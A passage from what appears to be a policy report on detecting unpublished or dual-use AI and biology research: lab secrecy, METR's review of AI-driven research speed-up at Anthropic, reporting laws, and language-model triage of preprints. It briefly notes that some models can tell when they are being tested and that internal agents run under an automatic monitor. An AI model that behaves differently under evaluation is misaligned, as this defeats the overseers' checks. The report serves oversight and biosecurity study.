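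ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says the embargo lasts up to six months, so six months may be the limit rather than the norm. It adds that DeepMind blocks some papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that make Gemini look bad. DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Such work could well matter for dual-use tracking, since it may explain how to get around a model's safeguards.

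According to Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that the changes tell researchers early on what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts could easily be true, because a laboratory can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that would help its rivals most. But all these articles retell one newspaper report with anonymous sources. That report is more than eighteen months old, and DeepMind may have changed its rules since.

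A tracker's lag doesn't include an embargo, because lag is measured from when an item first becomes public. If the invented training method had been held for six months pending permission and the tracker had collected it the day after its release, the lag would be one day. A reader can sometimes detect the delay from the models a paper uses for comparison. If the newest was released nine months before the paper, the authors may have finished their experiments long before posting it. Slow peer review or a small budget could produce the same pattern, so it is weak evidence of an embargo in a single paper and somewhat stronger evidence across all of a laboratory's papers.

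Permanent secrecy is harder to document, but a case from November 2026 is unusually clear because the company admits to withholding material that an outside group has seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of a report on how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks interviewing Anthropic's staff and analysing internal data the company provided. It then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of the public version can't tell whether the redactions hide one important method or many small improvements.

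Closed weights are a much poorer measure of secrecy. In March 2026, six of the top ten models on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between models' answers, had closed weights (Stanford HAI, 2026). But a company can publish a method and keep the weights, or release the weights and reveal very little about the training.

### Military and classified work

There is hardly any public evidence about classified AI research in 2025 and 2026. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that staff were unhappy about Google's deal with the Pentagon and that Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, resigned over the company's military work. This shows that a large developer works with the American military, but not that anyone has classified a new method. The military may only be buying access to existing models.

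The Chinese papers on ChatBIT and air combat also don't show how much military research is kept secret. They cover only work that somebody was willing to publish, which may be less sensitive than the rest.

Scher cites two American laws as precedents for government secrecy over research. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever produces it, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of a patent application that bears on national security. AI research has no general equivalent of the nuclear rule, so an American company's method normally stays secret only because the company chooses to keep it secret.

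A tracker should record the amount of classified research as unknown rather than zero. It should not estimate that amount from the number of open military papers, because a government that starts classifying more work will publish fewer open papers.

### Research that AI systems do inside companies

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on research by AI systems, and they are self-reported. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes measures of how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

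Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. "Leads" refers to AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reports no work at AL5.

AI either collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary writes that Claude collaborates on about 90%, which seems to count the work it leads twice. If the two categories together make up a little over 90%, and Claude leads over 25%, then it collaborates without leading on roughly 65%.

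Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating. The index also measures shares of work, not numbers of discoveries. Much of the 26% may be routine engineering that no human researcher would have written up either, and Anthropic gives no figure for new methods that remain unpublished. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much research AI automates. They propose other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. Those would help show how fast this kind of work is growing, but wouldn't identify individual results.

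METR's assessment is better evidence because outsiders made it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration and thinks AI assistance accounts for most of it. The scores come from Anthropic, so the assessment is only partly independent.

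Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That estimate should be heavily discounted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an earlier Anthropic report, had already warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. So people still direct most of the important unpublished research, and they could write it up if their employers let them. This may change soon. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and no company will write papers about everything that many agents try.

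Those agents do leave records, however. Anthropic passes all their actions through an automatic monitor, so an agent's unsuccessful experiment may be easier to find later than one a scientist abandoned and never mentioned. Anyone with access to the logs could search them for new methods, but outsiders don't have that access.

### Indirect signs and how much they prove

Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking whether researchers are obeying restrictions on AI research. Eight deal with covert projects, twelve with organisations that have declared themselves, five with the use of known chips, and three with stopping models and methods from spreading. Scher wrote the list for a hypothetical international ban on some research, so a tracker can use only some of the mechanisms. Search warrants and monitoring software on researchers' computers make sense when governments have agreed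 to enforce a ban, but no tracker has such powers, and a company that keeps a training method secret today normally breaks no law.

One of the mechanisms Scher includes, review of results before publication, would make tracking harder. Scher notes that researchers in high-risk fields would have to work less in public code repositories.

**Whistleblowers** can give the most direct evidence, because an insider may know both that a method exists and what it does. The DeepMind reports depended on insiders. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects, and suggests rewards like those from the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Without a ban, there are no penalties to fund such rewards, and an employee who reveals a lawful trade secret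 may face legal trouble. A single anonymous account is a good reason to look further, but the tracker should mark it as unconfirmed.

**Evaluations** can reveal a capability that no published method explains. Suppose a developer releases a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train and performs as well as a year-old model that took 10²⁵. Compute needs fall about threefold a year, so an evaluator would expect the new model to need around 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times what it used. An unpublished method could explain the difference, but so could better training data, practice on the test questions, or training on a stronger model's answers. The developer's compute figure could also be wrong.

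Under Scher's ban this test would be much more powerful, because governments would be restricting both compute and research, and any clear improvement would look suspicious. Even then, he would treat a surprising score only as a reason to investigate. Researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it, and some models can tell when someone is testing them.

Evaluators also need access to unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's acceleration is hard to see from its public releases alone. Someone who looked only at those could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. METR had scores for three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. An outside tracker would have had to wait for Anthropic to release them, which it may never do.

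**System cards** are documents in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually when it releases the model. They are good evidence of what a model can do and may mention how the company uses it internally. As thezvi notes, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up in research at 1.5 times or more, about six weeks before METR's report came out. But developers decide what to include. Google released a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model available as a preview, and British lawmakers complained that it lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations", as Fortune (2025) reported. A lack of detail may mean that the developer is withholding an important method, but it doesn't have to.

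**Patents** are excellent evidence when they exist, because an applicant has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. They are usually late, since patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing. They are also least likely to cover the methods a tracker most wants to find. A company can't easily tell whether a rival is using its training method internally, so it often has more to gain from keeping the method secret than from patenting it. The absence of a patent is therefore not evidence that the research wasn't done.

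Hiring is the weakest sign that a laboratory is withholding research. A language-model company that advertises for several virologists probably plans some work in virology, but that work could be safety testing. A stronger sign is a group of specialists that stops publishing altogether. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. A tracker could count each laboratory's papers by topic and look for similar gaps. It would have to allow for staff who had changed jobs and for indexes that take about two years to fill up, or it would mistake many ordinary gaps for secret projects.

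These signs are more convincing together than alone. If a model does far better than expected in virology, and its developer hired virologists the year before who have published nothing since, it is reasonable to guess that the developer has unpublished research in that area. The tracker would still only be guessing at the topic, and would know almost nothing about the method.

### What developers have to report

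The main reporting laws start from models, with the partial exception of the EU's AI Act.

| Law | What developers report | To whom | Does it reach methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models that pass 10²⁵ training operations; serious incidents; technical documentation on request | The European Commission, mainly its AI Office | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only if a method comes up in describing a risk or incident |
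| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Only if a method comes up in describing an incident |

The EU rules go furthest because they require technical documentation of the training process, including the methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them. If the group behind the invented training method used it in a general-purpose model and sold access in Europe, the AI Office could request a description. But it would have to know there was something worth requesting, and it may not. The Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and models solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that uses a new method only in an internal model may not have to report it.

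California's law covers internal use better. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using such models internally. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. A company could mention in its summary that a model now does much of its research, but the law doesn't require it to explain the methods the model discovers. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of redaction and justify it as far as they can without revealing the secrets. Those descriptions are worth collecting because they may be the only public sign that something is missing.

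California also protects whistleblowers, but only employees who handle serious safety risks and reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who knows only that the company has an unpublished way to train models more cheaply probably wouldn't qualify.

New York's law follows California's closely but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois SB 315 is also worth checking to see whether any of its duties are triggered by a method rather than a model.

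All three invented examples could fall outside these laws. The protein-design model isn't general-purpose and is far too small for the American thresholds. The flaw-finding program may run on someone else's model. If the group has tried the training method only in small experiments, there is no reportable model, and Barnett's catalogue suggests that methods often start this way. These laws could help a government learn about a dangerous model at a large company, but they are close to useless for finding a new method early.

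### Withholding research and reporting it in confidence

Companies have a reasonable case for not publishing everything. A training method may cost a lot to find but fit into a few lines of code that a rival can copy immediately. Scher similarly argues that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. Concerns about misuse apply to general training methods as well as to work on pathogens or hacking, because anyone who trains models can use those methods.

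Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the METR redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

Safety seems a good reason to withhold a method that would speed up every developer. But the company also has a commercial reason to withhold it, so outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. Safety doesn't justify the other practice reported at DeepMind, withholding comparisons that make its own models look bad, because publishing those would embarrass Google without helping anyone build a weapon.

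Reporting to a trusted body in confidence avoids much of this conflict. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a version of this in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, after GPT-4, when OpenAI had stopped disclosing the compute and design behind its models. Leading companies would voluntarily report a model's capabilities and computing needs to a government team of one policy manager and two technical experts. They would report before, during and after training, ideally starting at least a month before training began.

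They saw two main risks. The information could leak to rivals or criminals, so only a few people should see the full reports. Companies might also avoid tests that could produce bad news, so the government might have to promise limits on how it would use the results, perhaps including some protection from liability.

Their proposal covers capabilities and compute, not research methods. Extending it to methods would make a leak considerably more harmful, because a rival could use a leaked method without having to develop it, but could learn only roughly how much effort is needed from a leaked compute figure. A company could instead report what a new method achieves, such as the compute it saves and the abilities it improves, and leave out the instructions. That would be enough for a first warning, and the body could ask for more in the few cases that looked serious.

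Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that confidential access can work, at least when a company cooperates. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read a private version along with other internal data and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. The two estimates measure different things, since Anthropic compared research with and without AI, while METR estimated that capabilities were growing roughly twice as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

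METR could publish that correction without revealing any of the methods. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. But Anthropic chose the reviewer and could redact any non-public information, and although METR takes no payment, it accepts free use of companies' models. METR itself wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access close to that of its own risk teams. They would be better placed than any outside tracker to notice an important unpublished method, but their announced tasks, which are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measures, do not include looking for new methods.

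## Finding the dual-use papers among the rest

The public research alone is far more than a tracker's experts can read. Triage, or sorting the collected items to decide which ones an expert should see, usually has three stages. A keyword filter discards most of the collection, a language model scores the rest, and an expert reads the highest-scoring papers.

A keyword filter costs almost nothing to run, but it only matches strings of characters. A language model costs more per paper but handles differences in wording much better. It can identify an experiment on transmission between ferrets as a test of airborne spread, even if the abstract never mentions air, and it can produce a reason for its score. An expert is by far the slowest of the three, but can judge whether a method works and whether it adds anything to what is already public.

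Every stage loses some relevant papers. If each of the three stages keeps 90% of the relevant papers that reach it, the expert recognises only 73% of those in the collection.

People used to screen papers mainly by reading them. Older software mainly put the records in a helpful order for human reviewers (Adamidi, 2026, *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*). *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) reports screening 10,000 records within four minutes, which would take a person about 83 hours at 30 seconds per record. At the reported speed, a tracker could score 100,000 papers in 40 minutes, so it has less reason than before to start with a keyword filter.

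### The bioRxiv study

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tried the keyword and scoring stages on bioRxiv. It searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025 for terms from the 2024 American policy and the Australia Group's lists. The filter kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored the 1,000 most recent of these.

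The model scored each paper on 17 criteria. Nine came from the categories for dual-use research of concern, such as making a pathogen more virulent or changing which hosts it infects. Three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The researchers wrote the other five, which they call governance criteria, to identify practical details such as infectious doses and production methods.

Scores ran from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (explicit evidence). The order of the criteria can influence a model's answers, so the researchers scored each paper three times with the criteria in different orders and averaged the results. They flagged a paper if its average reached 3 on any of the 17 criteria.

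The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers (23.2%). It flagged 142 under the pandemic criteria, 114 under the dual-use categories and 53 under the governance criteria, with only 13 flagged in all three groups. If the model flagged the other 1,361 papers at the same rate, the total would be about 550, roughly 1% of the original collection.

A paper needs a score of 3 on only one of the 17 criteria to get a flag, and a 3 requires only "clear contextual evidence or partial direct evidence". One of the pandemic criteria is only whether the research involves a pathogen that could spread widely among people. In an example in the model's instructions, a study of H5N1 bird flu gets the top score on that criterion because of the virus it studies. A routine vaccine study on SARS-CoV-2 could therefore get a flag too.

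The 232 papers are candidates for expert reading, and many are probably ordinary infectious-disease research. Sharma and colleagues say they don't consider the flagged papers dangerous or their authors negligent. One of their examples, a study of a bat coronavirus related to SARS-CoV-2, had a legitimate public-health purpose but still averaged above 3 on three criteria.

### How consistent the scores were

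A model that gives the same paper a 1 on one run and a 4 on the next isn't much use for triage. Sharma and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between runs with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between scores for the same paper, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the scores among the papers at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version used here treats the scores as ordered, so a 0 and a 5 count as a bigger disagreement than a 4 and a 5.

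Percentage agreement would be misleading because most scores are zero. If 95% of the scores on a criterion were zero and the rest were 3, two unrelated sets of scores would still agree about 90% of the time.

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the statistic, recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 did not reach 0.80 on any of the 17 criteria. Its results ranged from 0.332, for details of how to synthesise or acquire a dangerous agent, to 0.797. Eight criteria reached the lower threshold, counting 0.668 as 0.67. Averaging three runs makes the final scores steadier than you would expect from these figures, but papers close to the threshold could easily gain or lose a flag if someone repeated the study.

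The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. It passed 0.80 on two criteria. According to the summary line in the paper's table, it passed 0.67 on ten, but the individual rows show only five.

The labels are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to reuse the results. All nine dual-use criteria have different names in the table of alphas than in the figures and definitions. The first three pairs of names are close in meaning, but the other six seem to describe different things.

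| Code | Name in the definitions | Name in the table of alphas | GPT-4.1's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | Altered host range | Enhanced transmissibility | 0.752 |
| D5 | Aerosol transmission | Enhanced virulence | 0.613 |
| D6 | Altered tissue tropism (which tissues a pathogen infects) | Immune evasion | 0.758 |
| D7 | Environmental persistence | Novel platform | 0.721 |
| D8 | Weaponisation | Scaled production | 0.531 |
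| D9 | Novel properties | Weaponisation | 0.668 |

A reader therefore can't tell whether the model was fairly consistent about host range or about transmissibility. The count of 232 doesn't depend on these labels.

Alpha also measures only whether a model is consistent with itself. A model that flagged every paper about influenza and nothing else could get a perfect score. Checking whether the flags are right would require a large set of papers that experts had already judged, which Sharma and colleagues plan for later work. The study has no precision or recall figures yet.

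Scores seem to depend heavily on the model used. The average across the 1,000 papers was 1.162 with GPT-4.1 but 0.19 with gpt-oss-120b. Part of that gap may be a mistake, because the higher average is hard to reconcile with the paper's graphs, which show very few scores above 1. Even so, a tracker that changes models should rescore its old papers before comparing one year with the next.

### The papers the filter excluded

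The keyword filter removed 50,352 preprints before they reached the language model. To check whether the filter had removed anything important, the researchers scored 500 of them at random, along with 500 random arXiv papers. The excluded bioRxiv papers averaged 0.020, and the arXiv papers averaged 0.001.

These averages are reassuring, but the paper doesn't report whether any of the 500 excluded preprints reached the flagging threshold. Each preprint received 17 scores, for a total of 8,500, so an average of 0.020 amounts to about 170 points. A single score of 3 is enough to flag a paper, so as many as 56 flagged papers would fit the average, although scattered scores of 1 and 2 seem a likelier explanation.

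Suppose none of the 500 had a flag. If the true rate among the excluded papers were 0.6%, a random sample of 500 would still contain no flagged papers about 5% of the time. Statisticians usually treat 0.6% as the highest rate consistent with finding none. So up to 0.6% of the excluded preprints, or about 300, could still be relevant by the model's standard. With an estimated 550 relevant preprints in the filtered group, the filter's recall would be 65% in the worst case. It could be lower if some of the 500 did have flags.

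The researchers also showed that their scores differed significantly from random scoring, which would average 2.5. This test is very easy to pass, because a program that gave every paper a zero would also pass it.

### Applying the method to AI papers

The study screened biology papers, so it can't show how well the method would find dual-use AI research. The published keyword list contains only names of pathogens, toxins and chemical agents. It includes "Influenza A virus" and "Avian influenza virus" but not "H5N1", so it could miss even some papers on listed pathogens. Like other lists of agents, it would probably also miss the invented protein-design model. Sharma and colleagues mention this weakness in agent-based policies, so their choice of filter is a little surprising.

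Reading only titles and abstracts is another serious limitation. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules. When researchers reversed its objective, it produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. A scoring model is unlikely to flag an abstract about making drugs safer. The toxicity predictor that the filter missed in the ten-paper example is one such case.

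Filtering by category label can also miss relevant models. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) selected protein-engineering models from an Epoch AI dataset for *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a weekend hackathon project. Their selection left out ESM-2 and ESM-3, two influential protein models, because the dataset labels them "general purpose".

A tracker of AI research would do better to replace the keyword filter with a language model that scores every abstract against a capability list. The prompt could instruct the model to consider what the method would do if someone reversed its objective or trained it on different data. It could also include an ordering from Chan and colleagues, who treat predicting a protein's structure, optimising an existing sequence, designing a working protein and building a viable organism as separate achievements. Without an ordering like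 this, every generative biology paper is likely to score about the same. The model should then process the full text of any paper that scores in the middle, since abstracts seldom include the training data and code links.

### How accurate a classifier can be

ETO tested its AI safety classifier on articles its staff had labelled by hand. Like dual-use research, AI safety has vague boundaries and turns up in many kinds of paper, so classifying it is a similar problem. Precision was 73.1% and recall was 79.8%, meaning that about a quarter of the articles the classifier picked out were irrelevant and it missed about a fifth of the relevant ones.

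These figures would probably be worse in a real collection. ETO also reports an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.5% across relevant and irrelevant articles. Together, the scores imply that around 31% of the test articles were relevant and that the classifier wrongly picked out about 13% of the rest. If only 2% of a collection were relevant, the same error rates would give a precision of about 11%. The real drop may be smaller, because ETO drew many test articles from conferences close to the topic, and ordinary AI papers should be easier to reject.

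People find the task difficult too. Two annotators independently labelled 256 of the articles and agreed on 75% of them. If each called about 31% of the articles relevant, they would have agreed on 57% by chance, and a chance-corrected measure like alpha would be only about 0.4, well below Krippendorff's threshold for even tentative conclusions.

Disagreement like this limits what any classifier can achieve. Some of its apparent mistakes will be labels that another expert would have chosen, and a better model won't remove them. Dual-use research is probably at least as hard to label, since the annotator has to imagine how others might use a method. Before buying a better model, a tracker should have two experts label the same few hundred papers and rewrite its definition wherever they disagree.

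### Why most flags are false alarms

Precision falls as relevant papers get rarer, even if the classifier doesn't change. For example, a hypothetical tracker collects 100,000 papers, of which 200 are relevant. Its classifier finds 80% of the relevant papers and wrongly flags 2% of the irrelevant ones.

- It flags 160 of the 200 relevant papers and misses 40.
- It also flags 2% of the other 99,800 papers, which is 1,996.
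- That makes 2,156 flags, of which 7% are relevant.

An expert who spent 20 minutes on each paper would need about 720 hours, or 18 full-time weeks, to read them all. That is four and a half hours of reading for each relevant paper found.

Small changes to the classifier have very different effects on the workload.

| Version | Papers read in full | Precision | Hours | Relevant papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
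| Original | 2,156 | 7% | 719 | 160 |
| False alarms cut to 0.5% | 659 | 24% | 220 | 160 |
| Recall raised to 95% | 2,186 | 9% | 729 | 190 |
| Quick look before full reading | 551 | 28% | 202 | 152 |

Cutting false alarms saves the most time, and better recall adds almost no reading. But lowering the score needed for a flag raises both recall and false alarms, so getting the results in the third row requires a better classifier.

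The easiest improvement is to take a quick look at each flagged abstract. If a person spends 30 seconds on each one, discards 80% of the false alarms and mistakenly discards 5% of the relevant papers, the tracker saves more than 500 hours and loses eight relevant papers. That seems worthwhile for most trackers, though one looking for a few very dangerous results might prefer to do the extra reading.

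The same arithmetic shows why the false-alarm rate is more useful than balanced accuracy when relevant papers are this rare. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of relevant papers that a model keeps and the share of irrelevant papers that it rejects. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis* reports balanced accuracies above 0.90 for seven language models, with the best at 0.96 to 0.98. A classifier that scores 96% on both shares would find 192 of the 200 relevant papers in the example, but would also flag 3,992 others, giving a precision under 5%. The original classifier has a balanced accuracy of only 0.89, but its precision is higher because it rejects more of the irrelevant papers.

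### An expert-scored list

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools relies much more on expert judgement. Webster and colleagues produced it in 2025 for RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The index covers tools, such as models that design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate, whereas the bioRxiv study covered papers.

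Chan and colleagues count 1,107 tools in the index, across 76 countries. Zakaria (2026), a researcher at RAND Europe, gives 1,131 in the presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. Chan and colleagues took their figure from the 2025 report, so RAND may have revised the total before the presentation in January 2026. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion. According to both sources, the assessors chose 57 state-of-the-art tools, about 5% of the total, for detailed assessment.

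The assessors rated each of the 57 tools on its capabilities for misuse, its maturity and its availability, then combined the ratings into one score. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes the main finding that 23% of the best tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. That is 13 tools, eight of them open. If the assessors had rated one open tool Amber instead of Red, the second figure would have been 58%. The scoring also partly accounts for that figure, because availability counts towards the total and so makes an open tool more likely to be rated Red. Chan and colleagues also report that the assessors found no correlation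 between a tool's capabilities for misuse and how accessible it was, which is more informative. Developers don't seem to be restricting the riskier tools more than the others.

The index is probably a better guide to individual tools than a language model's score, because experts who study a tool in depth can notice uses that its abstract doesn't mention. But the index goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 finalists had come out in the 18 months before the research, and a list from 2025 can't include anything released since. Tools outside the 57 also get no detailed rating, however dangerous they are, and nobody has measured what share of the dangerous tools became finalists.

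RAND plans to replace this snapshot with a continuously updated observatory. Automated web searches would look for new tools, a specialised language model would read their technical descriptions, and experts would review those it ranked highest. This is the same three-part process, with web searches replacing the keyword filter. RAND should publish the false-alarm rate once it has one, because the base-rate problem will apply here too.

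### The hazards of publishing flags

A flag can damage the reputation of someone doing legitimate work. With the illustrative classifier, a tracker that published all its flags would name more than 12 harmless papers for every relevant one. A university or funder that saw only the list might treat every paper on it as suspect. Keyword lists are also much more likely to flag some researchers than others. Lassa fever is on the bioRxiv study's list, so a West African laboratory that studies the disease because people nearby catch it would be flagged repeatedly.

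Authors could respond to tracking by leaving telling details out of their abstracts or posting somewhere less visible, making their papers harder to find. Sharma and colleagues accept that people could use tools like theirs for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. They say they focus on published studies rather than individual scientists, but they have promised to release their annotated dataset. If it includes each paper's identifier, anyone can easily look up the authors.

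Careful handling can prevent most of this harm. A flag should mean only that an expert ought to read the paper, and the tracker should keep the flag private until one has. The tracker can publish totals by topic, along with its criteria and error rates, without naming any papers. If it names a paper, it should give the expert's reasons and let the authors reply. Sharma and colleagues suggest letting authors declare dual-use content themselves with checkboxes on the preprint server. That would be less accusatory, but it would miss papers whose authors don't notice the dual use of their work.

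A published list may also help someone choose a tool for misuse. Everything on the list is already public, so a well-resourced state would probably learn little from it. But it could save a less capable group a lot of searching, particularly if experts had ranked the entries by danger.

It's uncertain how much this would help them. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study in which language models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve 153 novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In another study, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. Picking the right design tool is computer work, so a ranked list could speed it up, but the list wouldn't supply laboratory skills.

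The Global Risk Index doesn't name its 57 finalists, which Manlangit and colleagues interpret as a deliberate precaution. They follow the same practice and have withheld the data files that link tools to risks. Their project also shows the limits of secrecy, because in one weekend they used public data to identify 53 protein-engineering models from American and British institutions. They couldn't easily reproduce the experts' ratings, which are the most sensitive part of such a list and the part most worth withholding.

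Withholding them prevents outsiders from checking whether the 13 Red ratings are sensible. RAND intends to put summaries on a public website and give the detailed assessments only to trusted government audiences. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools. A tracker that rates a tool Red should still tell its developer directly, because the developer can add safeguards to the next version.

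The balance is different for software. If a tracker finds a program that exploits a flaw in a widely used product, thousands of people may need to install a fix, and they can't do that without knowing which product is affected. The tracker should normally tell the maintainers privately, wait for a fix and then publish. A biological design model often has no equivalent fix, so publishing its name helps defenders less and the case for restricting the list is stronger.

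## Measuring how much is missed and closing the gap

A tracker can check its filter by having an expert reread some of the rejected papers, but this won't detect papers that were never collected. It can estimate how many papers the collection is missing by checking it against an independent list, looking in it for items already known to matter, or comparing the results of two separate searches. Medical researchers have long used such tests on their literature searches, so most published examples come from medicine.

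### Checking against an independent list

The tester takes a list of research that someone else compiled, removes items outside the watch list's scope and dates, and looks up the rest in the tracker. If the tracker has 70 of 100 items, its coverage is about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 78%. The tester should also note why each missing item is absent, because an unwatched source needs a different fix from a late record.

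*An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* used the 2,014 trials included in 105 medical reviews as its reference list. MEDLINE, a large American index of medical research, had 1,456 of these trials (72%). The best of three search filters found 1,422 of those, a recall of 98% for the indexed trials but 71% for the whole list. The same filter found every indexed trial for 86 of the reviews but missed ten for one review, so a tracker should test each watch-list entry separately.

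The list used to test coverage has to come from sources the tracker doesn't already search. Epoch AI finds some of the models in its database through literature reviews, so testing the database against those reviews would make it look more complete than it is. Faulty records can also make a database look less complete. When Zhang and colleagues searched OpenAlex by journal number, for example, they missed articles it held.

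### Looking for items known to matter

The tester can also ask specialists for a short list of items that the tracker should have, then check whether it has each one, in which version, and when it arrived. Muon would be a good choice, because a tracker that has Moonshot's paper but not the original blog post recorded the method months late. The list should exclude any item used to write the search terms, because the search will find those by design.

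Asking specialists what a search missed is more informative when they find a gap than when they don't, because they tend to name well-known work. *Modular literature review* asked an expert panel what its health-policy review had missed, and the review already included every study the panel suggested. But 29 extra searches found four records that the review had probably missed. Reviewers had rejected one by mistake, and another had an abstract that left out the outcomes they were looking for.

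One example from AI is *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised ones. A repeatable version of its search found 85.8% of the known papers. By comparing the screening decisions with an independent rater's, Rezaee estimated that screening kept 93.8% of the relevant papers. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, about 80% of the relevant papers would get through both steps. The actual review may have done better, because Rezaee also followed citations.

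### Estimating the total from two searches

Capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count wild animals, can estimate how many items exist without a reference list. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the fish.

The same reasoning works for research. In an invented example, one search finds 120 relevant items and another finds 80, with 48 in both. The first search found 48 of the second search's 80 items, or 60%. If those 80 are a fair sample of all the relevant items, the first search found about 60% of the total, which must be about 200:

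N = (A × B) / overlap = (120 × 80) / 48 = 200

The two searches found 152 different items (120 + 80 − 48), so together they cover 76%. Neither found the other 48, which equals the overlap only by coincidence. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many cases of a disease go unreported, as in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*.

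The simple formula is biased for small samples. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, recommend a corrected version for them:

N = (A + 1)(B + 1) / (overlap + 1) − 1

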